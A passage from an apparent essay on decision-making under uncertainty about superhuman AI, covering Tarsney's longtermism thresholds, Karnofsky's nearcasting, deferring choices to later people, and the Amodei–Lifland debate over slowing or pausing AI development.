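| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Reducing the risk of extinction is the better use of the money if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years in the space scenario (r below about 0.000135), or less than about once every 83 million years on Earth (r below about 0.000000012). These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious assumptions. If $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to hold 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the second threshold would rise to 0.006, or about one event every 170 years.

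Because nobody knows r, Tarsney also considers what happens when people spread their confidence over many values, and finds that this favours longtermism. A 1% chance of settling the stars with r at one in a million is worth about 470,000 times the health programmes. But the case for longtermism may then rest on small probabilities of enormous benefits, and he notes that many people would call it fanatical to act on those.

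If the transition to superhuman AI happens this century, it will be over long before Tarsney's far future begins. Its effect should therefore be counted in the tiny change that the money makes to the chance of survival, and the value of the money is proportional to that change. A transition that wiped out 90% of what people had tried to achieve would cut the value by a factor of ten, whereas a tenfold mistake about r can change the value by a factor of 10,000 in the space scenario. So a severe loss of influence at the transition would not by itself defeat longtermism. Not knowing whether an action helps or harms would be far more damaging, because Tarsney assumes that the donor has got that right.

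### Planning for the near side, and nearcasting

People who doubt they can foresee what follows superhuman AI or mind uploading could plan only for the years before either arrives. They might protect power grids against AI-assisted hackers or help workers who lose their jobs. These plans need forecasts a few years ahead, the range in which forecasters have done best. They also need a rough idea of when the transition will come, since a thirty-year retraining scheme makes little sense if machines will be able to do the new jobs five years from now.

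Planning of this kind still makes an assumption about what comes later. A law that protects jobs this decade may also determine which companies build the first superintelligence, and anyone who judges the law only by its effect on jobs is in practice assuming that its later effects cancel out. DiGiovanni describes a more deliberate approach, in which people "bracket" the consequences they are clueless about and compare actions by the rest. Someone who accepts this approach would arguably prioritize helping people in the near term.

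In 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", a kind of forecasting that extends as far as the arrival of transformative AI. The forecaster assumes that it arrives through methods like today's, in a world much like today's, and asks what people should do. In one exercise, Karnofsky imagined a company that expected to develop such a system within a year and had six months to two years to take precautions before a rival was likely to deploy one. This let him discuss specific precautions, such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others.

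A nearcast needs only a conditional forecast, so Karnofsky didn't have to claim that AI would arrive soon, and people can redo the forecast whenever AI changes. But the advice is useful only if the real situation turns out to be similar enough to the one imagined. Lazar's technological horizon relies on much the same assumption. The advice also deals more with the company's last year of preparation than with the society that follows.

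### Leaving decisions to later people

If people expect to know more later, they can keep their options open by saving money, avoiding irreversible steps and writing laws that expire. For example, if one of two policies is worth 100 and the other nothing, guessing now has an expected value of 50. If waiting loses 20 but raises the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, its expected value is 90 − 20 = 70.

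That assumes people will still be able to choose later. If the chance of this is s, waiting is worth 90s − 20, and it beats guessing only if s is above 78%. The transition could easily push s below that, because savings may lose their value or power may pass to someone who doesn't care what the savers have learned. So waiting requires less knowledge of which policy is best, but some knowledge of who will be in charge. Saving isn't neutral either, because money in an ordinary investment fund helps to finance the companies that build AI.

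MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress decades of progress into a few years. They accept that people can leave many problems, but not all, to their better-informed successors, who may have superhuman AI advisers. Some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will pass, before such advisers exist. For example, a group that seizes power early might prevent anyone else from using good advice. Agreements to share power may also be easier to reach now, while nobody knows who will gain the most power.

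People can wait to set tax rates for an economy run by machines, because a legislature can revise them every year, but it is risky to put off deciding whether the owner of the first superintelligence has to obey the courts. To tell which decisions can wait, people need to foresee the order of events and which steps will be hard to undo. That requires less than a detailed picture of the future, but a mistake about the order could be serious. If AI becomes good at helping people seize power before it becomes good at giving advice, the people who were supposed to make the later decisions may never get the chance.

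### Slowing down to gain time

Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He doesn't propose a complete halt, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, then coordinate with one another within democratic countries, while governments sought a global agreement.

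Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, and believes this could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Whether the extra time is enough depends on how long the research takes. If critical capability is two years away and the research needs three, halving the pace of AI progress leaves a year to spare. If the research needs ten years, developers would have to slow progress fivefold. Slowing down also helps only if researchers can make progress without more advanced models to study. Amodei thinks they can, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

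Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two of slower progress is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

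Neither of them needs a detailed forecast of life after superintelligence, but both need to be right that slower progress is safer, that people will use the extra time, and that a less careful developer won't take the lead. They also need some idea of how much harm delay would do, since Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a year's delay meant 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to save as many of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The 20 million is only an illustration, but it suggests how precise the forecast would have to be. Someone could support the delay without knowing exactly how much it would cut the risk if they were confident the cut would be several percentage points, but not if they thought delay was just as likely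 to raise the risk.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, people can influence what happens after the transition by acting on systems they can examine today, which a complete prediction horizon would rule out. Although the incidents he cites can show that careless testing is dangerous now, they can't show that precautions that work on present models will work on a mind far more capable than its makers.
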